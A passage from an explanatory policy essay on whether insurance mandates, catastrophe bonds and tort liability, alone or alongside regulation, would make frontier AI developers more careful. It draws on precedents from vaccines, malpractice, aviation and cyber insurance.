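Insurers are cautious partly because one flaw in a popular model could cause thousands of claims at once, which removes the usual benefit of spreading risk across unrelated customers. Catastrophes are even harder to insure. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

Some people would therefore make insurance compulsory. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has proposed copying the rules for nuclear power, under which American plant operators must carry insurance and federal law limits their total liability. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to issue catastrophe bonds before licensing them. Investors would put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but could lose the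 money if a defined AI disaster occurred.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks an insurance mandate should cover only catastrophic risks, set high limits, and not let developers meet it through captive insurers alone. Ideally, Trout would have the leading developers jointly own one specialist insurer. It would have the expertise to inspect them, and because it covered them all, it could pay for safety research that no single company would fund. It would also have a strong interest in preventing an accident that damaged the whole industry's reputation.

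The limits on commercial insurance would also limit how much it slows a developer. If an insurer sold the developer in the delay example $20 billion of cover at a fair price, a 90-day delay would lower the premium from $400 million to $200 million. That $200 million saving would not justify a delay costing $600 million. Compulsory insurance would therefore help most with small companies, which could otherwise ignore any loss above their own assets. For the largest developers, the main benefit would be inspection by the insurer rather than extra money to pay for harm. Even that benefit would depend on developers having a legal duty to pay for the harm, so Weil and Arnold (2025) warned California's advisers that insurance probably would not work without liability.

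Sources disagree on whether the closest precedent, insurance against cyberattacks, succeeded. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone, standard in the 2010s. CSIS agrees that insurers' demands shaped corporate security, but says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify what customers were doing. AI developers release several new models a year, so a market that matured that slowly would miss most of the period that worries Amodei.

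### Evidence from other industries

Liability has changed what companies sell. In the early 1980s, parents began to sue the makers of a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, claiming that it caused brain damage. The Supreme Court described the consequences in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Manufacturers faced only nine such suits from 1978 to 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. In 1986 Congress created a compensation fund and restricted lawsuits because it feared that the country would run out of vaccine.

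The vaccine makers withdrew a product that doctors wanted children to have. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* raises a similar concern about software, warning that tort liability could bring the industry's dynamism "to a dramatic halt". Advocates of pacing might welcome a slowdown, but fear of lawsuits would not necessarily slow the most dangerous work. A developer might withdraw a medical chatbot, whose injured users can easily sue, while continuing to use a much more powerful model internally.

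The effect on safety is less clear, and the findings are mixed. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black compared hospitals in five states that limited malpractice damages with hospitals in states that did not. Preventable injuries to patients became more common after the limits took effect, which suggests that the threat of larger awards had made hospitals more careful. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016), Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena found that limits on damages made little difference to the quality of care, but that care improved where states began to hold doctors to a more demanding standard. If AI is similar, clear standards of reasonable care might matter more than the size of awards.

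Holding manufacturers liable may make the people who use a product less careful. In 1994 Congress ended most lawsuits against the manufacturer of a small plane once the plane was 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that accidents became less likely once planes passed that age, apparently because pilots and owners took more care. Businesses that deploy AI agents might likewise supervise them less closely if the developer always paid for the damage.

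W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore studied American manufacturers in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993). Companies with moderate liability costs did more research on their products than companies with low costs, but very high costs reduced that research. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that companies fear the damage a lawsuit does to their reputation more than the award. The delay example leaves reputation out, so it may understate how careful a well-known developer would be.

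Hospitals and manufacturers see many injuries a year and can learn from each claim which precautions would have prevented the injury. Frontier developers have no such record for large autonomous cyberattacks. Evidence from hospitals and manufacturers is therefore more useful for predicting how developers will treat ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice, than for predicting whether they would delay a model that has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe.

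### Lawsuits alone or lawsuits with rules

In *The Real AI Fear*, a *Wall Street Journal* column, Kessler (2026) argues that liability is much better than regulation at making companies safe. BMW and Mercedes received approval in Germany in 2024 for cars that let drivers take their eyes off the road. In 2026 both paused the feature in favor of systems that require drivers to stay alert. The companies cited costs, but Kessler is convinced they feared lawsuits, because a court would probably blame the driver for a crash with the simpler system and the carmaker for a crash with the more advanced one.

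Even if Kessler is right about the carmakers' motives, the example does not support replacing regulation with liability. German regulators had already approved the feature, so any fear of lawsuits was in addition to an approval process. It is also unclear whether the pause prevented any crashes. A carmaker can avoid liability without making its system safer, by leaving drivers responsible for it.

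Kessler has a better case where regulation is weak. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that California's SB 53 limits financial penalties to $1 million. If a 90-day delay loses a developer $600 million, it would lose $1 million in less than four hours. Even a small chance of a billion-dollar judgment would do more to slow it. But this is an argument against small fines and does not apply to an agency that can block a release.

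The investor Joe Lonsdale had made a case for liability, which Sacks shared online. Ten days before Kessler's column, Marcus replied to both men that the choice between liability and regulation was a false one. At the 2023 Senate hearing, Hawley had defended the threat of lawsuits by asking how IBM would like "to be sued for a hundred billion dollars". Marcus answered that he did not want to rule out litigation, but that existing law had gaps, for example in dealing with false information spread on a huge scale. He now says Hawley supports both liability and regulation.

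An article for the Institute for Law & AI argues that deep disagreement about AI risk makes liability indispensable. A legislature has to decide in advance how dangerous a model is. Under liability, regulators do not have to agree on the danger first, because a developer that thinks its critics are wrong can release the model and pay damages if they turn out to be right. This works well when the developer can pay, but not when the critics fear a disaster that would bankrupt it.

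In September 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now writes that they are emerging, and that relying mainly on lawsuits and penalties after the fact will become harder to defend. He still wants negligence law to cover AI, but he also wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work before anyone is harmed.

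Regulation and liability can each make up for a weakness in the other. A regulator could order every developer to wait 90 days, including one that could never pay for a disaster, but it might not be able to tell whether a company had used the time to look for problems. If the model later injured someone, a jury could examine what the company had done during those 90 days. The company would know this when the wait began, which would give it a reason to look for problems.
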